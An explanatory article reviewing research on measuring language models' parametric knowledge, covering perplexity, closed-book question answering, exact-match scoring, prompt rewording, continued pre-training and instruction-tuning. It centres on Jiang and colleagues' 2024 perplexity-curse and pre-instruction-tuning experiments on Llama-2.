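# Do Tests Underestimate What Language Models Know? The Effects of Model Size, Training and Instruction-Tuning

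## What does it mean to measure what a language model knows?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. It calculates these probabilities using numbers called weights. Models in 2019 had hundreds of millions of weights, and today's large models have many billions. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, which also stores facts in them. After training on enough text about Italian poets, a model will continue "Dante was born in" with "Florence". Facts that a model can produce from its weights, without consulting a document, are called parametric knowledge.

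Researchers can't print out a full list of these facts, so they ask a model questions and count the right answers. The model's measured knowledge is the share it gets right on a particular test, so it depends on the test as well as the model. This measure may well be too low. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) suggested that earlier studies may have underestimated how well language models can absorb facts from documents and later answer questions about them. They pointed out that those studies used small models or random starting weights, or did without exhaustive training or instruction-tuning. Each of these choices belongs to a particular stage of building a model.

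### From random weights to an assistant

A new model's weights are random numbers, so its predictions are noise. Pre-training then repeats one procedure over a very large body of text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the steps: the model predicts each token from the tokens before it, a formula turns the quality of those predictions into a single number (the loss), and backpropagation calculates how to shift the weights to make the true text slightly more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing what this simple process produces.

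This training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with the answer or with more questions, because quizzes and exam papers often list one question after another.

Suppose developers collected a model's training text before the film *Oppenheimer* came out in 2023. To update the model, they can run the same next-token training on the encyclopaedia article about the film, starting from the weights they already have, which is called continued pre-training. Jiang and colleagues use this article as their example, and the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" appears somewhere in the middle of it.

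Instruction-tuning is usually the last stage of training. The model is trained on questions or requests paired with good answers, such as the question of who edited *Oppenheimer* and the answer "Jennifer Lame". In the version that Jiang and colleagues use, the loss covers only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to produce answers but not to predict questions. Instruction-tuning is meant to teach the model how to respond, but a pair like this one also contains a fact, so the model may have learned a right answer from instruction-tuning rather than from earlier training.

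### What perplexity can and cannot show

The loss in pre-training is an average of surprisals. The surprisal of a token is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it: 0 bits if the model was certain, 1 bit if it gave the token a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter. Perplexity expresses the same average on a different scale. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T,

perplexity = 2^L, where L = −(1/T) · Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

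As an example, we can treat each of the last three words of "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" as one token and make up the probabilities a model assigns to them before and after it trains on the article.

| Token | Probability before | Surprisal before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| by | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.99 |
| Jennifer | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.98 |
| Lame | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.99 |

Before training, the average surprisal is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. After training, the perplexity is about 1.01.

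A perplexity of exactly 1 means an average surprisal of zero. Surprisal can't be negative, so it must be zero for every token, which means the model gave each token of the text a probability of 1. A program that always picks the likeliest next token will therefore reproduce the article word for word. Real perplexities stay slightly above 1, if only because many articles start from the same empty context and can't be told apart until the first few words have appeared. This hardly affects the reproduction, since any token with a probability above one half is still the likeliest one.

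Every probability in the formula is the probability of a token given the preceding words of the article. The formula doesn't include the probability of "Jennifer Lame" given the question "Who edited *Oppenheimer*?", so two models could both have a perplexity of 1 on the article and differ completely on the question. The article adds a difficulty because its sentence about the editing never names the film. As Jiang and colleagues point out, a model has to infer from the context that "editing" means the editing of *Oppenheimer* if it is to store the fact in a useful form. The loss doesn't require this inference, only that the model predict "Jennifer" after "Editing was handled by" given the earlier text of the article. A fact that a model can complete in a setting like the original one is an encoded fact, and if the model fails to produce it when asked in another way, that is a recall failure.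 Jiang and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-2 models still missed many questions about documents whose perplexity had fallen to 1, and they called this the "perplexity curse".

Perplexity on training documents measures something different from the perplexity figures that AI companies publish. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, analyses OpenAI's recent figures, which come from a held-out set of the company's own code. A low perplexity on held-out text reflects skill at predicting text the model hasn't seen, whereas a perplexity near 1 on a training document reflects memorisation.

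### Closed books, open books and exact match

To find out whether a model can use the fact about Jennifer Lame, we have to ask for it. In closed-book question answering, the model gets only the question and must answer from its weights. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) introduced the name and compared the task to an exam for which a student has to memorise everything beforehand. In the open-book version, the model also gets the source text, here the article on the film.

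The open-book score is a useful control. If a model cannot name the editor with the article in front of it, the failure has a cause other than memory, perhaps an unclear question or overly strict scoring. The smaller of the two Llama-2 models that Jiang and colleagues tested scored only 72.2% even with the source text supplied.

Part of the reason is exact match, the usual way of scoring short answers. It counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer word for word, ignoring small differences such as punctuation and articles. If the reference answer is "Jennifer Lame", then "The editor was Jennifer Lame" scores zero.

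Roberts and colleagues checked by hand how often automatic scoring marks answers wrong when they aren't. Of 150 answers marked wrong, they found that only 62% really were. In 20 cases the answer was right but phrased differently from the reference, as with "April 15" and "April 15th". In another 20 the reference list was incomplete. For example, when asked where the US launches space shuttles from, the model named the Kennedy launch complex, but the list included only "florida". The remaining 17 answers were to questions that have no definite answer without a date or a source. After correcting for these cases, they put the model's accuracy at 57.8%, while automatic scores for their largest models on the same questions were in the mid-thirties. The gap is large, but the correction rests on a sample of 150. Looser measures, such as checking whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the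 output, also accept long answers that mention the right name among several wrong ones.

### Why one test gives only a lower bound

Strict scoring can make a test miss what a model knows, and so can the wording of the questions. Researchers noticed the wording problem as soon as they began to test language models for facts. Those early studies date from 2019 and 2020, before chat assistants, and their largest model had 11 billion weights, but the reasoning still applies.

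In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built a test named LAMA from fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank correctly. The best performer was BERT, a Google model that, unlike those described so far, predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. On about 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata, the large version of BERT ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. It did so 74.5% of the time for one-to-one relations such as capital cities, and 1.4% of the time on a separate set of birth dates.

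Some of BERT's wrong answers were nearly right. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT ranked Rome first and Florence, the correct answer, second, with almost the same probability. For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, it gave "Labour" where the answer key had "Labor". The correct word was among BERT's ten most likely answers in about 60% of cases. I would not conclude that BERT knew 60% of the facts, though, because it could have guessed some answers. Its top five birthplaces for Conti were all Italian cities, which it could have guessed from his name alone.

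Petroni and colleagues had written one sentence pattern for each relation. They noticed that other patterns sometimes worked better, so they concluded that their test measured a lower bound on what the models knew. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) set out to raise that bound. (Zhengbao Jiang also led the 2024 study.) The team collected new patterns by searching Wikipedia for the words that join a subject to its object and by translating existing patterns into German and back, then tested the same BERT models on the same facts. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by" with "Intel", but it completed "DirectX is created by" with "Microsoft", which is correct. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a pattern about the positions of sports players raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points.

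With the same weights throughout, the smaller BERT model scored 31.1% using the original patterns, 34.1% using the best single pattern per relation, and 39.6% using a weighted combination of patterns. It scored 52.6% when a fact counted as known if any of the patterns brought it out.

The logic fits in one line. Let K be the set of facts in the weights and Aᵢ the set of facts that a model gets right under wording i. If every right answer comes from the weights, each Aᵢ lies inside K, and so

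|K| ≥ |A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …| ≥ |A₁|

Trying more wordings can only raise the lower bound on what a model knows. But that bound assumes that a correct answer shows knowledge, and a model can also be right by luck or by habit. More than half of the answers about native languages in this test were French, and a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0% without knowing anything about the particular subject. Jiang and colleagues therefore also reported an average that gives every distinct answer equal weight, under which that program scores 2.2%. On this stricter measure, the weighted combination of wordings raised the smaller BERT model from 22.8% to 26.6%, less than half its gain on the ordinary measure, from 31.1% to 39.6%. Rewording did bring out more knowledge, but the ordinary measure probably overstates how much. The 52.6% deserves even more suspicion,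 because dozens of attempts at each fact give the model dozens of chances to guess right.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that models at every scale tested, including frontier models, are still sensitive to wording. In one experiment, rewording only the wrong options of multiple-choice science questions cut the accuracy of models with 1 to 8 billion weights by about 12 or 13%.

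### Stored, elicited and added

Roberts and colleagues sought better answers by training a model instead of rewording the questions. They fine-tuned T5, a Google model in sizes from 220 million to 11 billion weights, on question-answer pairs with no source text, then tested it on new questions. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the smallest version scored 29.1% and the largest 50.1%. Accuracy on the validation questions typically levelled off after a few hundred training steps, which suggests that the model was mostly learning how to answer and drawing on facts it already had. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the argument used for BERT doesn't apply here.

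In a further experiment, they trained the largest T5 for another 100,000 steps before fine-tuning, using Wikipedia sentences with a name or a date blanked out, and its TriviaQA score rose to 60.5%. The score alone doesn't show whether the extra training put new facts into the weights or made old ones easier to reach. Blanking out random stretches of the same sentences brought no significant improvement, so exposure to the text was not enough by itself. But training on names and dates could still have stored facts that training on random blanks had missed.

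Stored, elicited and added knowledge are three different quantities. A model's stored knowledge is whatever its weights contain, whether or not any test finds it. Elicited knowledge is the part that a given question, prompt or other method brings out. Some of what a test brings out may have been added by the test itself or by a change in training. Pezeshkpour (2023), in *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, separates two ways of adding a fact: stating it in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, and fine-tuning the model on it, which stores it in the weights. Pezeshkpour also uses addition to measure what a model knows. If supplying a fact barely changes the model's predictions, the model presumably had it already.

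The cleanest way to test whether a model learned a film editor's name from an article is to control what it trains on. Researchers can train the model on articles about *Oppenheimer* and many other films, instruction-tune it on questions about only the other films, and then ask it who edited *Oppenheimer*. If it failed this question earlier but now correctly answers Jennifer Lame, the name must have come from the article or from some earlier text that mentioned her, because it wasn't in the tuning questions. To reduce the chance that earlier text was the source, Jiang and colleagues chose articles about 2023 that Llama-2 was unlikely to have been trained on already.

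## Which earlier studies were pessimistic, and why might they have understated knowledge?

Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups trained language models on documents and then asked them questions about the contents. The scores were mostly poor. Jiang and colleagues suggested in a footnote that the ability to learn from documents "might be underestimated" in this work because of small models, random initialisation, or a lack of exhaustive training or instruction-tuning. They gave this as a reason to repeat the experiment with larger models and did not present it as a finding about the older ones.

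The footnote and a later passage together cite five studies. One of them, Zhu and Li's 2023 work with invented biographies, started training from random weights, while the other four used models that already had general pre-training.

### Reciting a passage and answering questions about it

A low score on questions about a document can mean that the model never memorised the document, or that it did and still couldn't answer. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, measured memorisation and question answering separately. They tested BART-Large, a Facebook model with about 400 million weights that is trained to repair damaged text, on documents from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages and human-written questions about them.

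After instruction-tuning on SQuAD questions alone, BART answered 1.5% of new SQuAD questions correctly. Training it first on all of SQuAD's roughly 20,000 passages raised this to 1.8%. BART scored between 23% and 30% on three popular question collections, but many of their test answers also appear among the training answers. On one of them, WebQuestions, 604 of BART's 609 correct answers had appeared in its tuning data. SQuAD has much less overlap, so its low score is probably a better guide to what BART could recall.

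To test memory directly, Wang and colleagues blanked out the answers in each passage and had BART restore them, a task they called reciting. A restored answer counted only if the words after it, up to the next blank or for ten tokens, were also right. BART restored 2.2% of the answers before training on all the passages and 2.7% after. It had hardly memorised anything, so we can learn little about its recall from its 1.8% score on questions.

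With fewer passages, BART did memorise most of what it needed. The table below gives the results for three smaller sets, with the question scores converted from percentages to counts. Human judges marked the answers.

| Passages | Answers restored in the passage | Questions right without training on the passages | Questions right after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.3% | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
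| 160 | 72.6% | 4 of 93 | 6 of 93 |
| 547 | 66.3% | 15 of 306 | 21 of 306 |

Reciting fell to 34.3% with 1,094 passages and to 3.9% with 6,020, which is a failure to memorise. The failure to answer is clearest at 547 passages, where training raised reciting by 63 percentage points (from 3.6% to 66.3%) but correct answers by only 2.

Recall failure doesn't explain all of that gap, because the instruction-tuning also disturbed BART's memory. The model trained on 160 passages restored 72.6% of the blanks before tuning but only 10.9% after. The tuning may have damaged the stored facts, or BART may have kept them but become worse at completing passages. Wang and colleagues then added labels that marked each input as a passage or a question. With the labels, BART still restored 51.4% of the blanks after tuning, so about half of the facts were still in the weights, but it answered only 10.8% of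 the questions.

Wang and colleagues tried a different kind of tuning, training BART to write out the relevant passage before answering, and correct answers on the 160-passage set rose from 6 to 19 out of 93. Asked how people abbreviate "Southern California", the ordinary version had answered "Southern California", while the new version reproduced the sentence containing "SoCal" and then answered correctly. The tuning used different passages from the test, so it couldn't have supplied the missing facts. Some of the gain might still come from better guessing, because the researchers didn't test a BART that had the new tuning but had never trained on the test passages.

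Exact-match scoring also marked some correct answers wrong. On the largest of the three sets, it accepted about 7 answers where the human judges accepted 21. For example, it rejected "10th" when the expected answer was "10th century".

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which did worse than BART. They argued that GPT-3 probably had the same problem, because its design and training were similar. But GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many weights as the largest GPT-2, so this is a large extrapolation, and Jiang and colleagues had reason to question inferences of this kind.

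### Learning from the news

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, used far more text. They continued the pre-training of a 737-million-weight version of T5 with four passes through 221,779 news articles. They then tested it on 797 fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts that appeared in the news but that human checkers could not find in T5's earlier web training text. One sentence left a blank for the character Alicia Braga plays in a superhero film.

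T5 filled 3.77% of these blanks exactly right, and 17.75% on a larger, easier set built from reworded sentences in the articles. Some of this performance predated the news training. On a looser measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, T5's score rose from 3.19 before the news training to 5.84 after it on the harder set, and from 14.49 to 22.53 on the easier one.

T5 had no instruction-tuning before these tests. Jang and colleagues did include some practice on questions when they repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-2 of about the same size. They trained it on a tenth of the articles for eight passes, then tuned it on 5,000 examples for one pass. Its score on questions about the news rose from 4.3% to 5.79%. A little instruction-tuning was evidently not enough to produce a high score, although the model and the amount of text also changed.

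Their results on old facts look more like hidden knowledge. After the news training, T5's score on facts that don't change, such as birthplaces, fell by almost half, from 24.17% to 12.89%. But when the researchers fine-tuned T5 on TriviaQA questions, the version with the news training scored 26.51%, close to the 28.38% of the version without it. Perhaps most of the old facts were still stored and the fine-tuning made them accessible again. Jang and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning could also have taught T5 some of the facts again, and that overlap between training and test questions could have helped.

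They also had a reason not to train for longer. T5 forgot slightly more after eight passes through a tenth of the articles than after four passes through all of them, even though the eight passes took a fifth as many training steps. Further passes could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. T5 named Satoshi Nakamoto as the founder of bitcoin after each of the first two passes, but answered "Yuri" after the third and "Xiaobo" after the fourth.

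Hu, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models*, studied models that receive documents one after another, like news. They tuned several GPT-2-type models, the largest being GPT-J with 6 billion weights, on questions and answers. They then trained each model on a stream of between 1,170 and 3,001 articles or paragraphs and questioned it about them. They called the improvement from ordinary next-token training "nearly negligible".

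They suspected that ordinary training puts too little emphasis on the words that carry facts. For example, in the text "The UK Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Reports suggest", a slightly outdated model may already give "Rishi" a fair probability, because Sunak was a well-known politician before taking office. It will give "Reports" a low probability, because almost any word can start a sentence. The loss is therefore higher on "Reports", so the less useful word can affect the weights more.

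Hu and colleagues trained a small network to correct this by assigning an importance to each token, with the goal that an 82-million-weight version of GPT-2 could answer a question about a document after a single update. The same network also helped much larger models, including GPT-J. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, it raised the score on a stream of news articles by about 31% relative to the starting point. Ordinary training had done poorly on the same documents, so that poor result was not a fixed limit of the model.

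GPT-2 XL had also learned more from ordinary training than its answers first showed. Its score on questions about the news stream gradually fell as it trained on the articles, and an improvement appeared only after another round of instruction-tuning at the end. A test before that round would have suggested that the model had learned nothing. However, many of the models showed no significant improvement even after the extra round.

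Hu and colleagues reported most results as changes from each model's starting score. *Online Adaptation of Language Models with a Memory of Amortized Contexts* (2024) follows their procedure and gives absolute scores. After ordinary training on the news stream, exact match was 1.62% for the 82-million-weight model, 5.11% for GPT-2 XL and 12.43% for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2. The paper gives no scores from before the training, so Llama-2 may already have known more of the answers.

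### Larger models that still learned little

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) is less open to the objection that its models were too small, because it used three models with 7 billion weights each. It compared continued pre-training with retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant text and puts it in the prompt. To test whether the models could learn new facts, it used 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability.

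The researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles about these events, repeating the articles at most five times. In a second version, they added ten rewordings of each piece of text.

| Model | Before training | After training | After training with rewordings | Before training, with retrieval | After training, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 81.0% |
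| Llama-2 | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 32.6% |
| Orca 2 | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.0% |

Retrieval did much better. But Llama-2's result is a poor measure of what it had stored, because training pushed its score below the level of guessing. With retrieved text in the prompt, Llama-2 scored 58.5% before training and only 32.6% afterwards (last two columns). This suggests that training damaged its ability to answer even when it could read the relevant text, so its closed-book failure was partly a failure to handle the test.

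Orca 2, a version of Llama-2 that Microsoft had already instruction-tuned, gained 5.5 points from the same articles that lowered Llama-2's score by 13.4. This fits the idea that instruction-tuning helps, but Mistral, a base model, also gained slightly. None of the three was instruction-tuned after being trained on the articles, a step that Ovadia and colleagues thought might improve the results.

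The problem persists in more recent models. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 32.7% of a set of SQuAD questions before training and 32.2% after training on the 200 passages the questions came from. It started far above BART's score, but training on the passages produced no measurable gain. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of test to a stream of SQuAD passages, using an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B.

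### Which weakness belongs to which study

Jiang and colleagues said that the first three studies used small models and that the study by Ovadia and colleagues lacked instruction-tuning. They did not say which studies lacked exhaustive training, so the entries below for that weakness are judgements based on the experiments.

| Study | Small model? | Random initialisation? | Exhaustive training missing? | Instruction-tuning missing? |
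|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, about 400 million weights | No, except in one control | Yes for the full collection; much less so for the smallest sets | No |
| Jang and colleagues | Yes, 737 million | No | Yes, four passes in the main experiment | Yes for T5; GPT-2 had a little |
| Hu and colleagues | Mostly, from 82 million to 6 billion | No | Yes, documents came as a stream | No, all models had it beforehand |
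| Ovadia and colleagues | No, 7 billion, like the smaller Llama-2 in the 2024 study | No | Probably, at most five passes | Yes after the articles; Orca 2 had it beforehand |

The only weakness all four studies might share is too little training, and that doesn't explain why BART failed on passages it could recite. Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both used instruction-tuning, so a lack of it can't explain their low scores.

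### Too little stored, or too little recalled

If we leave lucky guesses aside, a closed-book score is the product of two shares:

score = s × r

Here s is the share of the tested facts that the model has stored, and r is the share of those stored facts that the test brings out. A score of 6% could mean that the model stored 60% of the facts and produced a tenth of them, in which case the test understates its knowledge by a factor of ten. It could also mean that the model stored 6% and produced them all, in which case the score is accurate.

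Strictly speaking, a test underestimates a model's knowledge only when r is low. If a small or briefly trained model stored very little, a low score is correct for that model, though it may be a bad guide to what larger models can do after longer training. Jiang and colleagues were concerned with this broader ability, so a low s also matters to their argument, because it makes it harder to generalise from one model to others.

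A small model might do badly on a test because it has too few weights to hold the facts, or because it stores sentences in a form that is hard to use for answering questions. Researchers could check by training models of several sizes on the same documents and measuring both reciting and answering. If the small models recite less, they have stored less. If all sizes recite equally well but only the larger ones answer, then small models have more trouble recalling what they stored. Even then, researchers would need another method that gets the answers out of the same weights to show that the test understated a small model's knowledge.

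Random initialisation is more likely to affect recall. A network that starts from random weights can memorise a biography without having learned how questions relate to text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 had an advantage because its pre-training included both documents and questions. A direct test would be to give only one of two copies of a network general pre-training, then train both on the same documents with the same tuning. If both could recite the documents but only the pre-trained copy could answer questions about them, the starting weights would be the cause.

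Stopping training early mainly reduces what the model stores. BART, for example, had seen all 20,000 passages but could recite almost none of them. To test whether this explains a low score, researchers can continue the same run until perplexity is close to 1. If reciting and answering improve together, the earlier score was low because the model had not yet learned the facts. If the model could already recite them and only its answers improve, the extra training has made existing knowledge easier to use.

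The lack of instruction-tuning is the most likely cause of underestimation in the strict sense. An untuned model may have a fact in its weights but continue the question with another question, or answer in a form that the scoring rejects. Researchers can test for this by tuning the model only on questions about other documents, as described earlier for *Oppenheimer*. Any new correct answers must then come from better guessing or from facts that were already in the weights. The late improvement of GPT-2 XL in Hu and colleagues' experiments is an example.

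These tests work only if one thing changes at a time. Llama-2 scored higher in the 2024 study than the older models did in earlier studies, but it was also larger than most of them, trained for longer on different documents, and answered different questions. We can't tell from that comparison alone which of these differences mattered, or whether the older models knew more than their answers showed.

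## What happened when large pretrained models were trained exhaustively?

Jiang and colleagues followed up their footnote with an experiment that had none of the four weaknesses. They took Llama-2, which already had general pre-training, trained it on new articles until it had almost memorized them, instruction-tuned it, and then asked it questions about the articles. It did far better than BART or T5 in the earlier studies, but even the larger of the two versions missed more than half of the questions.

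### The standard recipe

The two versions of Llama-2 had 7 billion and 70 billion weights (7B and 70B). The new articles came from Wikipedia's "2023" category, and the researchers kept only the first section of each, which summarises the rest and is dense with facts. They called the collection Wiki2023. Publicly available language models wrote about five questions per article, with instructions to cover everything in the summary, name the subject in every question and keep answers to a few short phrases. The name matters in a closed-book test because nobody can answer "Who handled the editing?" without knowing which film the question is about.

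The researchers randomly picked 256 film articles for the test and kept the other 1,720, with their questions, for training. At about five questions per article, the test has roughly 1,260 questions, so one percentage point is about 13 questions. The models trained on the text of the test articles but never on the questions about them.

The first experiment was continued pre-training, in which 7B trained on the 256 test articles ten times and 70B trained on them five times. The second followed the standard recipe of documents first and instruction-tuning afterwards. The models trained on all the film articles, including the 1,720 extra ones, and then on the questions about those 1,720. The researchers stopped after one pass through the questions because further passes usually lowered the score.

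| Exact match on the test questions | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, closed-book | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| After continued pre-training | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| After the standard recipe | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Before training, open-book | 72.2% | 78.2% |

The scores in the first row are low, which suggests that Llama-2 had not seen most of these facts before. They aren't zero, perhaps because publicity for films released in 2023 often began in earlier years and because some answers are easy to guess.

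A natural measure of success is how much of the distance to the open-book score the training covers:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (open-book score − score before)

The share of the gap closed was (30.3 − 9.5) / (72.2 − 9.5), or 33%, for the 7B model and (46.4 − 17.2) / (78.2 − 17.2), or 48%, for the 70B model. Continued pre-training alone closed 29% of the gap for 7B and 40% for 70B, so most of the improvement came without the full instruction-tuning.

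Strict scoring is only a small part of the problem. Jiang and colleagues also counted how often the reference answer appeared anywhere in the output, and on that measure the standard recipe closed 38% of the gap for the 7B model and 52% for the 70B model. Training can still take a model past the open-book score, because that score comes from a model that had practiced this kind of question on only a few examples. *SELF-TUNING* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a later training method that did so for Llama-2 7B on a similar test.

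The dataset isn't public, so other researchers can't rerun the experiment exactly. In *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the film dataset from the published instructions. Their Llama-2 7B started at 5.6% exact match. After training on the documents and instruction-tuning, it scored 46.9 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. Jiang and colleagues had reported 47.4 for the same model on a similar measure, so the modest result doesn't seem to depend on one set of questions.

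### The perplexity curse

To see how the score changes as a model memorises the articles, Jiang and colleagues trained the 7B model repeatedly, varying the number of passes and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Each run gradually lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its starting value, so a ten-pass result comes from a separate run, not from training a five-pass model for longer.

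They tracked the perplexity of the articles, the score on the film questions, and the score on Natural Questions, a 2019 collection used to check older knowledge. As perplexity fell towards 1, the film score rose and the model lost some of that older knowledge.

Among the runs that reached a perplexity of 1, those with more passes or a higher learning rate usually answered more questions, until the learning rate became too high. A researcher who stopped training as soon as perplexity reached 1 could therefore have stopped too early. Jiang and colleagues suggest that more aggressive training makes a model rely less on "deceptive patterns" in the documents, though they did not test this. Such a pattern might, for instance, let a model complete the sentence about Jennifer Lame without connecting her to the film.

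The "perplexity curse" refers to the many questions that the 7B model still answered incorrectly at a perplexity of 1. Jiang and colleagues modelled the name on the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

At a perplexity near 1, the model has stored nearly all the tested facts, so s is close to 1 in the previous section's formula, score = s × r. The missing answers must then be mostly recall failures, so r is low. Since 7B answered only 72.2% of the questions when given the article, dividing its score of 30.3% by 72.2% gives a fairer estimate of r, about 42%. The same calculation gives 59% for 70B, but this estimate is less certain because the training curves cover only 7B.

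Instruction-tuning could have lowered s again by disturbing the model's memory, as it did with BART. To check, the researchers mixed the test articles back in during instruction-tuning so that the model couldn't forget them. The score was 30.2%, almost the same as before. Later work looked for the cause in the documents. *SELF-TUNING* and *Where is the answer?* (2024), for example, examine whether models have more trouble with facts that come late in a document.

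### How much depends on exhaustive training?

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment without exhaustive training. They also trained Llama-2 7B on the opening paragraphs of new Wikipedia articles, this time about people. They made five passes over 127 test biographies, at one sixth of the learning rate Jiang and colleagues had used.

Perplexity fell only from 8.41 to 7.28, and exact match rose from 2.87% to 3.62%. The standard recipe brought exact match to 5.13%, against an open-book score of 31.83%. That closes about 8% of the gap, compared with 33% in the original study. Perplexity is a better basis for comparing the two experiments than the number of passes, because Jiang and colleagues used batches of 256 documents and Zhang and colleagues used batches of eight. It shows that the model in the second experiment had barely memorised the biographies. That model also forgot very little,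 as its score on Natural Questions went from 16.05% to 16.00% after continued pre-training. The articles and questions differed between the studies, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the training curves well. A similar experiment on the same model can make it look almost unable to learn from documents if training stops early.

In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three models on a collection of updated Wikipedia articles and tested them with questions after every pass. Perplexity fell steadily, while the share of correct answers went up and down. They then trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on just 100 articles for 100 passes. Its score peaked at 37 to 38% between the third and fifth pass and later dropped to 20 to 23%.

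That final score is below the roughly 30% the model scored before this training, so the model must have lost something it already had. Its accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions also fell from 50% to below 30% within ten passes, which is not far above guessing. This looks at least partly like a loss of the ability to answer questions at all. Mousavi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models on raw text alone, with no questions mixed in to preserve that ability. They also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Their result shows that lower perplexity brings more correct answers only under some training conditions, though it doesn't overturn the curves for Llama-2 7B.

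### Questions before documents

Jiang and colleagues thought that the standard recipe might have things in the wrong order. A question and its answer usually concern one simple fact, whereas an article packs many facts into sentences that depend on one another. If a model first learned how people ask for facts, it might store the facts from later articles in a more usable form. They called this approach pre-instruction-tuning. In its best version it has three steps:

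1. The model trains on questions and answers about the training films, such as who edited *Oppenheimer*, without the articles.
2. It trains on the same questions and answers together with the articles they come from.
3. It trains on the test articles, such as one about *Barbie*, without the questions about them.

The researchers then ask the model about *Barbie*. They developed this version from several simpler ones. In the table, "questions" means questions about the 1,720 training films.

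| Order of training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe: all articles, then questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All articles and questions mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Questions, then test articles | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| Questions, then training articles, then test articles | 32.5% | 54.6% |
| Questions with training articles, then test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| Questions, then questions with training articles, then test articles | 48.1% | not reported |

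Training on questions alone helped the 70B model far more than the 7B model. When the training articles were added as a separate stage, the model's accuracy on the questions it had just learned fell from almost perfect to 30% while it trained on the articles. Combining questions and articles in one stage prevented this drop, and the 7B model's score rose to 45.4%. Starting with a stage of questions alone raised it to 48.1%, which closes 62% of the gap to the open-book score. Placing that stage after the combined one gave only 44.4%.

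The order of questions and articles also mattered within the combined stage. The 7B model scored 45.9% when each pass presented the questions just before the matching article, and 43.2% when they came just after it. The difference was larger when the researchers grouped all three repetitions of an example together, with scores of 38.2% for questions first and 27.2% for the article first. Jiang and colleagues concluded that a model should learn how people ask for knowledge before it learns to absorb it from complicated documents.

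Repetition accounts for a good part of the improvement. The 45.4% score came from three passes through the combined stage. With a single pass, the 7B model scored 33.3%, only three points above the standard recipe, which also used one pass through the questions. Five passes gave 45.8% and ten gave 46.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because the standard recipe used ten passes through the training articles. Extra passes through the questions usually hurt performance when they came at the end, so repetition seems to help mainly when the questions come early.

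Another possibility was that the questions taught the model which words in an article were important. To test this, the researchers trained 7B on the test articles with full weight on words that appear in the answers and half weight on all other words. It scored 27.7%, against 27.6% without the weighting. This method is cruder than the learned weights of Hu and colleagues, which did help, so the result rules out only a simple version of the idea.

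Pre-instruction-tuning also worked when the training questions and articles covered subjects other than films. On the film questions, 7B scored 36.9% and 70B scored 55.2%, compared with 23.6% and 42.8% for the standard recipe with the same change of subject. In a small test with 93 suitable questions from real users, found through Google's "People Also Ask" feature, 7B answered 27 correctly after pre-instruction-tuning and 20 after the standard recipe.

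Zhang and colleagues confirmed the benefit of pre-instruction-tuning on their biographies, though not all of the details. This method raised exact match from the standard recipe's 5.13% to 11.61%, and the version with an initial stage of questions reached 20.06%. But mixing all the documents and questions together did just as well, at 20.67%. The benefit also hardly carried over to a new subject. After training on questions about people, the model scored 4.50% on films, against 3.77% for the standard recipe.

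### Why 48.1% doesn't correct 30.3%

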